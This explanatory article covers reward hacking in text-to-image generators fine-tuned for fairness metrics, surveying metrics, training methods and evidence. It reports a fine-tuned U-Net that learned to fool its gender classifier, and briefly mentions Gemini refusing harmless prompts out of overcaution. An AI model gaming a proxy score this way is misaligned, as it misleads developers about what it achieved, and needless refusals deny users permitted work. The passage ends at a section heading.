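# Reward hacking when generative models are optimised for fairness metrics

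## What a fairness metric measures and what it means to hack one

Reward hacking occurs when training raises a system's score without producing the improvement the score is meant to measure. Researchers know it best from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It can also arise when developers train a generative model, one that produces images or text, to depict people more fairly. Fairness here concerns who appears across many outputs, and developers cannot train for this directly. They use a number instead, which can improve while the people depicted stay much the same. The evidence is limited, and almost all of it comes from image models.

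Suppose a text-to-image generator is asked twenty times for a portrait of a doctor, and fourteen of the portraits look like men and six like women. That result would be ordinary. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* (2026) reports an average of 68.5% men across 4,400 images of anaesthesia, pain-medicine and intensive-care staff from four generators, and up to 90% for leadership roles. The developers want an even split, so they add a classifier, a second model that labels each portrait female or male, and train the generator further on a reward that is highest when the classifier counts ten of each. Eventually it does. The generator may now depict as many women as men, or it may produce some portraits that the classifier labels female but most viewers would take for men.

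Most generators in this literature are diffusion models. They are trained by adding random noise to real images in many small steps, typically a thousand, until only noise remains, and teaching a network to reverse the process. To make a new image, the model starts from fresh noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's written prompt. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so a single prompt corresponds to a distribution of pictures and of the people in them. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a narrower purpose, can shift that distribution.

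### From the goal to the score

Fairness is a property of the output distribution, as *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) puts it. A single portrait of a doctor, for example, is neither balanced nor unbalanced. Developers therefore aim for a target distribution, which is the share of each group they want among the outputs for a prompt. Turning that goal into a reward takes several steps, and each can fail independently.

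A fairness metric for generated images can only measure sensitive attributes as perceived, because a generated doctor has no gender, race or age, only an appearance that viewers interpret. Someone also has to choose the categories, and the score leaves out anyone who does not fit them. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, began with eight race categories and merged them into four because the classifiers they trained struggled to tell some of them apart. They treated gender as binary and acknowledged the limits of doing so. Onoda and colleagues used five race categories.

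An attribute classifier then labels the images instead of a human viewer. Even good classifiers make mistakes. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested its classifier on 518 generated images and found that it got 97.9% of gender labels right, 95.4% of age labels and 92.3% of race labels. It got all three right on 89.7% of the images, so about one image in ten had at least one wrong label.

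The next step is the count, which covers a finite sample. A generator that depicts women and men with equal probability will produce ten of each in only about 18% of batches of twenty, and a split of 14 to 6 or more uneven, in either direction, in about 12%. The fourteen men in the example are therefore fairly weak evidence about the generator. The problem grows with the number of categories. Onoda and colleagues calculate that a uniform generator would show all five of their race categories in 86% of 16-image batches, but all ten combinations of race and gender in only 7%.

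The last step is the metric, which turns the counts into one number.

### Three metrics for the same twenty portraits

The measured share of group $a$ is $p_a$, and the number of groups is $K$. In the example, $K = 2$ and the shares are 0.7 and 0.3.

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, use the distance from uniform shares, which they call statistical parity:

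$$\sqrt{\sum_a \left(p_a - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)^2}$$

Zero is best. The example gives $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.28$.

Shen and colleagues take the gap between every pair of groups and average the gaps:

$$\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} |p_i - p_j|$$

Zero is again best. With two groups there is one pair, and the gap is 0.4.

Chen and colleagues use normalised entropy, a measure of how evenly the outputs spread over the categories:

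$$\frac{-\sum_a p_a \log p_a}{\log K}$$

This runs from 0, when every output falls in one group, to 1, when the shares are equal. The example scores 0.88.

| Men and women among 20 | Distance from uniform shares | Mean pairwise gap | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 and 8 | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| 14 and 6 | 0.28 | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| 18 and 2 | 0.57 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| 20 and 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |

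With two groups, the three metrics always rank splits the same way, but they differ in how much they improve with each step towards an equal split. Going from no women to two women in twenty adds 0.47 to the entropy, while going from six to eight adds only 0.09. Each of the other two metrics improves by the same amount in both cases. A reader who sees an entropy of "0.88 out of 1" might also think the example is nearly fair, even though a split of 14 to 6 looks uneven.

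Scores for different attributes also can't be compared directly when the attributes have different numbers of groups, because the metric's maximum depends on that number. Shen and colleagues measured a mean pairwise gap of 0.67 for gender and 0.42 for race in the unmodified Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. The maximum, reached when every image shows the same group, is 1 for two gender groups and 0.5 for four racial groups. The gap for race was therefore 84% of its maximum, and the gap for gender was 67%.

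Sample size also affects the score. Zhang and colleagues computed theirs on 16 images per prompt, sorted into four skin tones. A generator that drew each tone with probability one quarter would produce exactly four images of each in roughly 1.5% of batches, and the measured distance from uniform would average about 0.2.

All three formulas take labels as their only input. Anything that changes the labels changes the score, whether or not it changes the people.

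### What counts as hacking

The score in these examples is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal. In the broad sense, reward hacking means raising the reward through a gap between the proxy and the goal, without the intended improvement. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the true objective as $r^*$ and the proxy as $\tilde r$, and call the difference $r^* - \tilde r$ the proxy gap. Hacking occurs when optimisation moves the model towards outputs that score high on $\tilde r$ but do worse on $r^*$. They connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

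*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It defines a proxy as unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is extremely demanding, because across all stochastic policies, meaning all the ways a system might randomise its behaviour, it holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. The proof assumes that rewards add up outcome by outcome, so it does not carry over directly to a metric on a whole distribution. A simpler argument works for the doctors example. If viewers read some kind of portrait as a man but the classifier labels it female, a generator could fill half its output with such portraits and the rest with ordinary men, and earn a perfect score. Hacking is therefore possible in principle, though this argument does not show how often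 training leads to it.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a stricter definition based on comparison with a base policy, which for image models would be the generator before fine-tuning. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on what the base policy does. Hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the base policy had. In one example, a traffic simulation uses average speed as a proxy for total commute time. Speed is a sensible proxy for ordinary driving, but under optimisation the simulated cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast and left the drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The definition needs a threshold because a mediocre result is not obviously a hack, and the base policy is a natural choice because the designer would have done better not to optimise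 if the result falls below it.

The two definitions can give different results in the doctors example. Suppose the classifier counts ten men and ten women after training, but human viewers still see fourteen men and six women. The reward has risen but the actual gender balance has not improved, which is hacking in the broad sense. It is not hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the generator is no worse than before. If viewers now saw sixteen men and four women, both definitions would apply. The broad definition is more useful for fairness work, because a developer who reports a balanced model based on the classifier's count is wrong in either case.

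Onoda and colleagues used a method that rewards a set of images jointly, and they varied the size of the set. As the set grew from 5 to 13 images, the fairness score computed with the training classifier kept rising, while the scores from two outside classifiers levelled off. The last part of that rise looks like hacking in the broad sense, although this is an inference from automatic scores, with no human judges. It is not hacking by the stricter test, because the outside scores stayed well above those of the original generator.

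Shen and colleagues also observed this directly. When they fine-tuned the U-Net, the network that removes the noise, the classifier gave some images one gender label although they looked to people like the other. The pattern is better documented for rewards other than fairness. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on several quality and prompt-matching rewards. Under each reward, scores rose while the pictures acquired duplicated limbs, warped objects and bodies blended with other things.

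### Failures that resemble hacking

A wrong score can also come from ordinary classifier error, with no optimisation involved. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, worked out the arithmetic. If women make up a share $p_w$ of the portraits and men $p_m$, and the classifier recognises them correctly with probabilities $\alpha_w$ and $\alpha_m$, the expected measured share of women is

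$$p_w \alpha_w + p_m (1 - \alpha_m)$$

With 30% women and 97% accuracy on both groups, the measured share of women is 31.2%. The mistakes on the larger group outnumber those on the smaller one, so the generator looks slightly fairer than it is. To measure such errors in practice, Teo and colleagues paid people to label about 9,000 images from each of two face generators. A classifier with about 97% accuracy gave a share for one gender that was off by 4.98% of its true value, and the error reached 17.13% in other set-ups. Some earlier papers had reported fairness improvements of 2.35% or less. Nobody had trained the two face generators against the classifier, so this is measurement error. A developer can distinguish measurement error from hacking by having people label images from before and after training. If the classifier's error rates stay the same, it is measurement error, but if they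 grow in the direction that improves the fairness score, hacking is the likelier explanation.

A model can also learn what the developers intended but fail to apply it to new prompts. Fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues reduced the mean pairwise gap for race from 0.42 to 0.09 on prompts that followed the training template but named new occupations. On 40 freer prompts from a web dataset, such as a request for an oil painting of a philosopher reading, the gap fell only from 0.39 to 0.30. Onoda and colleagues found that training the generator FLUX.1-dev on prompts about people in general did not improve the gender balance for occupations. The two sets of prompts lean towards opposite genders, so a change that helps one may hurt the other. Both shortfalls can occur even when the classifier labels the images correctly.

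Optimising for fairness can also worsen qualities that the reward leaves out. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of Stable Diffusion for skin-tone diversity alone. The skin tones in its images moved closer to equal shares, with the distance from uniform falling from 0.567 to 0.479, but its score on ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences between images, dropped from 0.273 to 0.093. If the skin tones really did become more varied, the fairness reward worked as intended and the drop in ImageReward was a side effect.

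Whether a drop in quality counts as a hack or a side effect depends on how broadly the developers state their goal. Hong and colleagues treat a rise in one score and a fall in others as evidence of reward hacking, which makes sense if the goal is a better picture overall. If the goal is only to change the distribution of people depicted, the same drop in quality is a side effect. Either usage is defensible, but developers who choose between them after seeing the results can classify most failures as side effects.

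### Choosing the target

The discussion so far has treated an even split as the goal. That is a choice, though it is partly hidden because all three metrics give their best score to equal shares. Shen and colleagues note that absolute equality may not always be ideal, and they trained one model towards a split of 75% young and 25% old people.

For doctors, the obvious alternative to an even split is the actual workforce, but workforces differ. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* (2026) gives the share of men among American ophthalmologists as 73%. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2025) gives 47% for specialty doctors in the NHS England workforce. With those shares in place of $1/K$ in the distance formula, the fourteen men and six women score 0.04 against the American target and 0.33 against the English one, compared with 0.28 against an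 even split. Training would therefore push the generator towards more men under the American target and fewer under the English one. Entropy cannot be used to measure closeness to the American target, because it is highest at an even split. A generator that matched the target exactly would score 0.84, and a reward based on entropy would train it away from the match.

Even within one country and one specialty, the share of women depends on whom one counts. In American adult critical care, women are 27.3% of attending physicians and 34.7% of trainees, according to *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (2026). *Generative AI in Medicine* (2025) found that its images were partly representative of today's physicians but, in most specialties, included a smaller share of women than current residents do. Someone who wants images of the profession as it is will choose a different comparison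 group from someone who wants to show students what kinds of people might join it.

Some prompts determine what the target should be. A request for surgeons in a London hospital in 1850 calls for nearly all men, so an even split would be an error. In February 2024, Google paused the generation of images of people in Gemini, its conversational app, because some of the images were inaccurate or offensive. The feature had launched about three weeks earlier. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned it to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players may well want that. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as requests for a specific type of person or a particular historical setting. Separately, the model had become too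 cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

Raghavan mentions no reward, classifier or fairness score, so this is not a documented case of reward hacking. According to Google, the tuning did produce a range of people, and the mistake was to seek that range for every prompt.

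## How a fairness score becomes a training signal

A fairness metric scores a whole set of images, but training makes individual images more or less likely. The twenty doctors, fourteen labelled male and six labelled female, have a mean pairwise gap of 0.4. That gap shows that the set leans towards men, but not which portraits the generator should produce less often. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the credit assignment problem, where several actions jointly produce one score and training requires knowing how much each contributed.

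Many of the methods use policy gradients. The generator produces images, a reward scores them, and training makes the generator more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The change to the generator's weights $\theta$ follows

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i R_i \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_i \mid c)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x_i$ is one image and $R_i$ is the reward credited to it. The gradient term is the direction that makes $x_i$ more likely, so training makes images with a positive reward more common and those with a negative reward rarer. In a diffusion model, the reward is computed only once the image is finished, and every denoising step gets the same credit.

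The simplest choice for $R_i$ is to give every image the score of the whole set. *CASI* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is a valid way to raise a set's expected score, although it doesn't identify which images contributed to it. If a generator depicts women 30% of the time, replacing a portrait of a man with one of a woman in a set of twenty reduces the gap by about 0.09 on average. Over enough sets, portraits of women therefore receive more reward. The signal is weak, though, because chance alone moves the gap by about 0.2 from one set to the next. Larger sets make the signal for each image weaker relative to chance, because an image's influence on the score shrinks in proportion to the size of the set, while the chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the size.

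A shared reward can make a model perform worse. Cheng and colleagues trained a language model that writes five search queries at once to find advertisements. The model scored 60.3 before this training, 43.3 after training with one reward shared by all five queries, and 66.7 when each query also received its own credit. Finding advertisements is very different from generating portraits. The training reward also only approximated the auction result, so the lack of separate credit for each query may not explain the whole drop.

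An older alternative, the difference reward, compares the score of the set with and without one member. Removing a man from the twenty doctors leaves thirteen men and six women and narrows the gap from 0.40 to 0.37. Removing a woman widens it to 0.47. Each man would get a credit of about −0.03 and each woman about +0.07. For a fairness metric, this takes almost no extra computation, since the images are already labelled and only the counts change.

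### One reward for sixteen images

Zhang and colleagues at Pinterest and MIT used the shared reward in January 2024. They ran a captioning model on 240 million Pinterest images of people and discarded captions that mentioned race or ethnicity. The remaining captions served as prompts, and the fairness reward did not use the original images. In each round of training, Stable Diffusion 2 generated sixteen images for each of 128 prompts. A classifier sorted each set of sixteen into four skin tones, and every image in the set received the same reward, the negative of the set's distance from equal shares of the four tones.

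Before updating the generator, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average reward of the whole training batch from each image's reward and divided the result by the batch's standard deviation. The comparison has to extend beyond one set because the sixteen images in a set share the same reward. If they were compared only with each other, every difference would be zero and the generator would learn nothing. *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on generating biological molecules, avoids this problem by producing several groups under the same conditions and comparing each group's diversity with the average of the others.

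The training reduced the distance from uniform from 0.556 to 0.453 on portraits of 100 occupations, and from 0.576 to 0.498 on 200 descriptions of people with various objects. These numbers mean little without the ends of the scale. The worst possible set has all its images in one of the four tones, which gives

$$\sqrt{\left(1 - \tfrac14\right)^2 + 3\left(0 - \tfrac14\right)^2} = \sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.866$$

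The best realistic score is not zero but about 0.2, the average for a perfectly fair generator on sixteen images.

If the three less common tones had equal shares, a distance of 0.556 would mean that the most common tone made up 73% of the images, and a distance of 0.453 would mean 64%. Most of the skew remained, but how much depends on the number of images per prompt in these tests, which Zhang and colleagues do not state. If they used sixteen, as in training, the generator closed a little under a third of the gap between its starting score and a fair generator's score. If they used a very large number, it closed about a fifth.

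RAFT, a simpler method that repeatedly fine-tunes a generator on its own best-scoring images, came close to the same result. It reached 0.464 on the occupations, but Zhang and colleagues found its images over-saturated and less realistic.

### A target class for each image

A few months earlier, Shen and colleagues had avoided having to divide a score by using a distributional alignment loss, which assigns each image a target group and then trains the generator to move the image into that group. Training lowers a loss, so a loss works like a reward with the sign reversed.

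The generator first produces a batch of $N$ images for one prompt, and a classifier estimates the probability that each image belongs to each group. For image $i$ these probabilities form a vector $p^{(i)}$. The method then draws $N$ labels at random from the target distribution and hands one to each image, choosing the assignment $\sigma$ that requires the smallest total change:

$$\sigma^* = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert p^{(i)} - u^{(\sigma_i)} \right\rVert_2$$

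Each $u$ is a label written as a vector, with a 1 for its own group and 0 elsewhere. This is an optimal transport problem, which means finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Averaging the assignment over all possible draws gives each image a most likely target class $y^{(i)}$ and a confidence $c^{(i)}$ in that target. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left[c^{(i)} \ge C\right] \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\!\left(h(x^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\right)$$

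The cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is large when the classifier $h$ gives the target class a low probability. Images with confidence below the threshold $C$ are excluded.

With the twenty doctors, the method in effect ranks the portraits by the classifier's probability that each shows a woman. The six labelled female come first. The seventh portrait, labelled male, gets a female target whenever the random draw contains at least seven women, which happens 94% of the time. The chance of a female target is 87% for the eighth portrait, 75% for the ninth and 59% for the tenth. From the eleventh on, a male target is more likely. The method therefore gives female targets to the four portraits whose male labels are least certain. With a threshold of 0.8, chosen here for illustration, training would push only the seventh and eighth portraits toward female and leave the ninth to twelfth alone.

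This choice keeps the changes small and concentrates training on images near the classifier's dividing line, where a slight alteration may change the label.

Shen and colleagues lower the loss by backpropagation, calculating how each pixel affects the classifier's output and then how each of the generator's weights affects the pixels. Policy gradients need only a number from the classifier, whereas this method uses the classifier's internal workings to guide how an image should change. With the exact gradient, training made no progress after 1,000 iterations in a test with a simpler loss. The generator applies the same network many times to make one image, so the exact gradient contains long products of terms from different steps, and these products become huge and erratic. Shen and colleagues removed them by treating the half-finished image at each step as fixed, and gave all steps equal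 weight.

The method lowered the mean pairwise gap for gender from 0.67 to 0.23 on 50 occupations that were not in the training prompts. With two groups, this means the larger group shrank from about 84% to 62% of the images. The best of four earlier methods reached 0.47. Shen and colleagues generated 60 images per occupation, and at that sample size a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.10 by chance. They evaluated the images with separately trained classifiers, so the gain does not depend entirely on the classifier that supplied the loss.

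The improvement was limited to the attributes in the loss. When Shen and colleagues trained for race alone, the gap for gender rose slightly, from 0.67 to 0.74.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that backpropagating through a reward model makes hacking more likely, because training has direct access to that model's gradients. In their experiments, two such methods trained on a human-preference reward produced over-detailed images with high scores. This remains a hypothesis for fairness rewards, although Shen and colleagues did get the mislabelled faces described earlier when they fine-tuned the U-Net.

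### Rewards computed from the counts

A third approach still uses policy gradients but gives images in the same set different rewards. Chen and Foussereau tried two versions of it in *Diminishing Stereotype Bias in Image Generation Model using Reinforcement Learning Feedback*, a course project at the University of California, Berkeley. For each, they fine-tuned an early Stable Diffusion model on a single prompt.

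Their first reward, $R_{\text{shift}}$, is the classifier's probability that an image shows the underrepresented gender. Scoring each image separately removes the credit assignment problem, but the reward no longer includes the target proportion. A portrait of a woman earns the same reward whether women make up 3% or 49% of the output. Chen and Foussereau started from the prompt "photo of the face of an electrical engineer", which gave mostly men. After eight training steps, all the images showed women. The share of women moved by almost 12 percentage points per step, too fast to stop at half.

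This observed overshoot was predictable, since Chen and Foussereau designed the reward to test whether they could shift the balance at all. The generator did exactly what it was rewarded for, so the problem was a badly chosen objective more than classifier error. But a developer who watched only the average reward would have seen steady improvement as the generator moved past an even split.

The second reward, $R_{\text{balance}}$, depends on the share $q$ of images in the batch that the classifier labels female:

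$$R_{\text{balance}}(i) = \begin{cases} +\,|q - 0.5| & \text{if image } i \text{ is in the minority} \\ -\,|q - 0.5| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the doctors example $q$ is 0.3, so each image of a woman gets a reward of +0.2 and each image of a man gets −0.2. The average reward over the batch is $-2(q - 0.5)^2$, which is highest at an even split. The individual rewards shrink toward zero as the batch approaches that split. On the prompt "photo of the face of a mechanical engineer", the average started below −0.25, meaning that less than 15% of the images were of women, and came close to zero within twelve steps. Of the sixteen images that Chen and Foussereau show from the end of training, eight are of women.

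They also had the impression that faces were becoming more neutral in gender. A count does not show whether a generator is depicting more women or more people of ambiguous gender, and they left the question open. The classifier's reported 100% accuracy also deserves some caution, because it comes from sixteen images of mechanical engineers, a group that probably included few women. On a broader sample of 192 images, accuracy was 74%, or 81% when they excluded images in which no gender was identifiable.

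### Fair-GRPO

Chen and colleagues, a different team, published a fuller version of the counting approach in May 2026 together with their HoloFair benchmark. They call it Fair-GRPO, after group relative policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method that generates a group of outputs for each prompt and rewards those that do better than the others. Here the group is twenty images. If $N$ is the size of the group and $N_k$ is the number of images that the classifier puts in category $k$, every image in that category starts with the reward

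$$r_{\text{base}}(k) = \log\frac{N - N_k + \epsilon}{N_k + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. With fourteen men and six women, each man gets $\log(6/14) \approx -0.85$ and each woman gets $\log(14/6) \approx +0.85$. With ten of each, everyone gets zero.

With more than two categories, the formula needs a correction. If five race categories were equally common, each would have four images, and every image would receive a reward of $\log(16/4) \approx 1.39$ even though the set is already balanced. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the average of $r_{\text{base}}$ over the categories, which makes the reward zero at perfect balance. They then clip the result to between −5 and +5, which matters mainly when a category is missing. If all twenty portraits are of men, for instance, the logarithm is a very large negative number and each portrait gets −5.

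Finally, they add up the rewards for gender, age and race with equal weights, so an image can gain on one attribute and lose on another. Suppose the five race categories have 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1 images. After centring, an image in the largest category gets −2.22 for race, and the only image in a category gets +1.13. Leaving age aside, a woman from the largest category scores −1.37 in total, while a man who is the only person in his category scores +0.28. Training would push towards more portraits like his and fewer like hers, even though women are the minority, because the formula uses separate counts for each attribute and does not count combinations.

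Before the update, Chen and colleagues standardise the total using a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt. If these match the current batch's figures and gender is the only attribute, each of the fourteen men gets −0.65 and each of the six women gets +1.53. Any rule that gave all the men one value and all the women a higher one would produce the same two numbers, so the exact formula matters less than it seems to in a two-way split. The logarithm does affect the relative weight of different attributes and batches.

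The method also allows targets other than an even split. For a desired share $p_k$, Chen and colleagues replace the base reward with

$$\log\frac{N p_k + \epsilon}{N_k + \epsilon}$$

If the target is the 73% share of men among American ophthalmologists, a set of fourteen men and six women has slightly too few men. Each man would get a reward of +0.04 and each woman −0.11, so changing the target reverses the sign of the reward for the same pictures.

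Rewards of this kind can only reinforce what the generator already produces. If it depicts a woman in one of every hundred images, about 82% of groups of twenty will contain no women and so nothing to reward. Shen and colleagues' loss avoids this limitation because it can push an image of a man towards being classified as a woman even when the batch contains no women.

### How the combined score works

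Chen and colleagues report their results on their own scale, the Multi-attribute, Group-wise Bias Index (MGBI). It builds on normalised entropy, which reaches 1 when shares are equal, and combines results from two kinds of prompt.

Neutral prompts ask simply for a person. Chen and colleagues compute the normalised entropy $h$ for gender, age and race and take the geometric mean, which they call intrinsic diversity (ID):

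$$\text{ID} = \left(h_{\text{gender}} \cdot h_{\text{age}} \cdot h_{\text{race}}\right)^{1/3}$$

Other prompts include one of nine descriptions that tend to bring out stereotypes, such as "aggressive", "poor" or "professional". Each description gets its own geometric mean in the same way. From these nine values Chen and colleagues take the 10th percentile, $\text{CA}_{0.1}$, which lies between the lowest and the second lowest. The final index is

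$$\text{MGBI} = \sqrt{\text{ID} \cdot \text{CA}_{0.1}}$$

Geometric means make it hard for a high score to compensate for a low one. For example, SDXL, another openly available generator, had the highest ID of the eight models tested, 0.82, but its $\text{CA}_{0.1}$ was only 0.29, so its MGBI was 0.48.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Fair-GRPO raised the MGBI from 0.521 to 0.677. ID rose from 0.73 to 0.82 and $\text{CA}_{0.1}$ from 0.37 to 0.56, so most of the gain came from the prompts with descriptions. The original model already scored 0.987 for gender on neutral prompts, which left little room for improvement. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also improved, from 0.655 to 0.788.

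Progress on gender balance was uneven. For an "aggressive" person, the gender entropy rose from 0.05 to 0.45, which means the rarer gender went from about 0.5% of the images to about 9%. For a "successful" person, the entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.31, and the rarer gender's share fell from about 8% to between 5% and 6%. The same classifier supplied both the training reward and the labels used to compute the MGBI, which limits what the team can conclude from its own check for reward hacking.

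### Newer ways to assign credit

The methods from 2023 and 2024, which were tested on early versions of Stable Diffusion, are now mainly of historical interest. Chen and colleagues found that many debiasing methods made for those versions do not transfer directly to Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a different architecture. Newer models also show smaller crude skews on neutral prompts, and more of the bias appears with particular descriptions.

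*LightFair* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses no classifier during training. It adjusts the text encoder, the part of the generator that converts the prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. The encoder comes from CLIP, a model that places texts and images in a shared space, with related items close together. Han and colleagues found that the embedding of "CEO" is closer to images of male CEOs than of female ones, while the embedding of "nurse" is closer to images of female nurses. Across 80 occupations, the more unequal these distances were, the more skewed the generated images tended to be.

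Their method adjusts the encoder until a neutral prompt is equally far from each group. For every occupation they generate images from explicit prompts, such as "female doctor" and "male doctor", and average the embeddings to get a centre for each group. If $s_a$ is the cosine distance from the neutral prompt to the centre of group $a$, $\bar s$ is the average of these distances and $K$ is the number of groups, the main part of the loss is

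$$\ell_o = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{a}\left(s_a - \bar s\right)^2}$$

This is zero when all the distances are equal. There is no set of outputs to score, so there is no credit to assign. They generate an image using the original encoder for the early denoising steps, which settle the general content, and the adjusted encoder for the later steps, when features such as hair and faces appear.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Han and colleagues' method reduced their measure of gender bias from 0.73 to 0.30, while Shen and colleagues' method reached 0.38 in the same test. The results varied by 0.08 and 0.07 over repeated evaluations, so the difference between the two methods is not large. Han and colleagues' method has a clearer advantage in training burden, which they put at about a quarter of that of existing methods.

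LightFair replaces one proxy with another by training on distances measured with CLIP instead of a classifier's output. Han and colleagues prove that equal distances lead to equal shares under certain assumptions, but the remaining bias of 0.30 suggests that the assumptions hold only roughly. Shen and colleagues warn that CLIP may also have biases of its own. An encoder could in principle satisfy the distance condition while the generator's output stayed skewed. Han and colleagues measured the final shares with a classifier, but they did not train against it, so training did not directly reward outputs that the classifier mislabels.

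Other recent work keeps the set-level reward and divides it more carefully. *SetPO* (2026), a method for language models, measures how much each answer adds to the diversity of its group and adds a multiple of that amount to the answer's usual training signal. Onoda and colleagues do something similar for images with their method MultiMaxPO. For each category $d$, such as a perceived race, a model gives every image a score $r_d$ between 0 and 1, and the set counts only its best score. In the simplest version, the credit of image $i$ is what the set would lose without it:

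$$A_i^d = \max\left(0,\; r_d(x_i) - \max_{j \ne i} r_d(x_j)\right)$$

An image receives a lot of credit if it is the first example of a missing category, and none if it is a second clear example of a category the set already covers. In practice, Onoda and colleagues average this credit over many smaller subsets of the images, so more than one image per category can receive some.

Onoda and colleagues compared MultiMaxPO with a count-based reward modelled on Fair-GRPO, using five race categories and 200 occupations on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their fairness score has a maximum of 1, which means equal shares. Measured with the model that supplied the training scores, fairness rose from 0.42 to 0.48 with the count-based reward and to 0.66 with MultiMaxPO. Measured with FairFace, a classifier that neither training run had used, it rose from 0.49 to 0.56 and 0.77 respectively. The improvement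 is less likely to be an artefact of the training scores because it also appeared with an outside classifier. However, the count-based reward was the researchers' own version, so the result does not show exactly how Fair-GRPO itself would have performed.

### What the reward depends on

The table shows what fourteen portraits labelled male and six labelled female would earn under four of these rules, before any standardisation.

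| Rule | Each portrait labelled male | Each portrait labelled female |
|---|---|---|
| Shared distance from uniform, as in Zhang and colleagues | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Difference reward on the mean pairwise gap | −0.03 | +0.07 |
| $R_{\text{balance}}$, from Chen and Foussereau | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Fair-GRPO, from Chen and colleagues | −0.85 | +0.85 |

Like the metrics, these rewards depend only on the classifier's output. Instead of a final label, $R_{\text{shift}}$ and the distributional alignment loss use the classifier's probabilities, which carry more information. In all four lines of work, from Zhang and colleagues to Fair-GRPO, the fairness signal depends on how the classifier categorises the people in the pictures, and no human viewer contributes to it.

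If the classifier mistakes one of the fourteen men for a woman, the counts become thirteen and seven, and under Fair-GRPO his portrait receives a reward of $\log(13/7) \approx +0.62$ instead of −0.85. Training then makes portraits like his more common, as it would a woman's. Chen and colleagues' classifier got about 2% of gender labels wrong on its test images, which came from generators not trained against it. An error rate that low barely affects a single count. But if the errors cluster around a recognisable kind of face, every round of training rewards the generator for producing more such faces.

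## How a generator can satisfy the classifier without changing who is depicted

Shen and colleagues found such faces when comparing several ways of fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 to reduce gender bias. The generator has two main trainable parts, the text encoder that reads the prompt and the U-Net that removes the noise. Shen and colleagues trained each part separately and then both together. In a fourth version, they left both parts unchanged and trained only five "soft tokens", lists of numbers placed before the prompt as if they were words.

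| Part trained | Mean pairwise gap for gender | Similarity to original image (CLIP) | Similarity to original image (DINO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | – | – |
| Five soft tokens | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| U-Net | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Text encoder and U-Net | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The last two columns compare each image with the one the original generator makes from the same prompt and starting noise. Identical images would score 1. DINO, unlike CLIP, is an image model trained without captions.

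On these numbers, the U-Net looks like the best single part to train because it gives the smallest gap and changes the images least. But some faces had poorer skin texture, and the classifier labelled some portraits as one gender when they looked to people like the other. Shen and colleagues write that the model had become "more capable at misleading the classifier", and they call this overfitting. They observed the failure directly but on a small scale. Only the lead author reviewed the portraits and marked the mismatched labels, and the paper shows examples instead of giving a rate.

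The U-Net version's high similarity scores could have been a warning. For the gap to fall from 0.67 to 0.22, at least 22% of the portraits had to change label. Training the text encoder changed about as many labels but altered the images much more. Shen and colleagues also tested two earlier methods that edit concepts inside the generator. These scored 0.83 and 0.84 on CLIP similarity and left much larger gaps, of 0.59 and 0.47. They explain this weak result by noting that better representation of minority groups requires some visible change. By the same reasoning, a method that changes many more labels while altering the images even less deserves suspicion. This is only an inference from averages, and the similarity scores also reflect clothing and background, which the U-Net version may have preserved better.

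The U-Net version still scored well on the separate gender classifier that Shen and colleagues used for evaluation, so this check did not reveal the problem. Either the mislabelled portraits were too few to affect the average, or this classifier mislabelled them too. The second explanation is plausible because classifiers trained for the same task often share weaknesses.

### Training the text encoder instead

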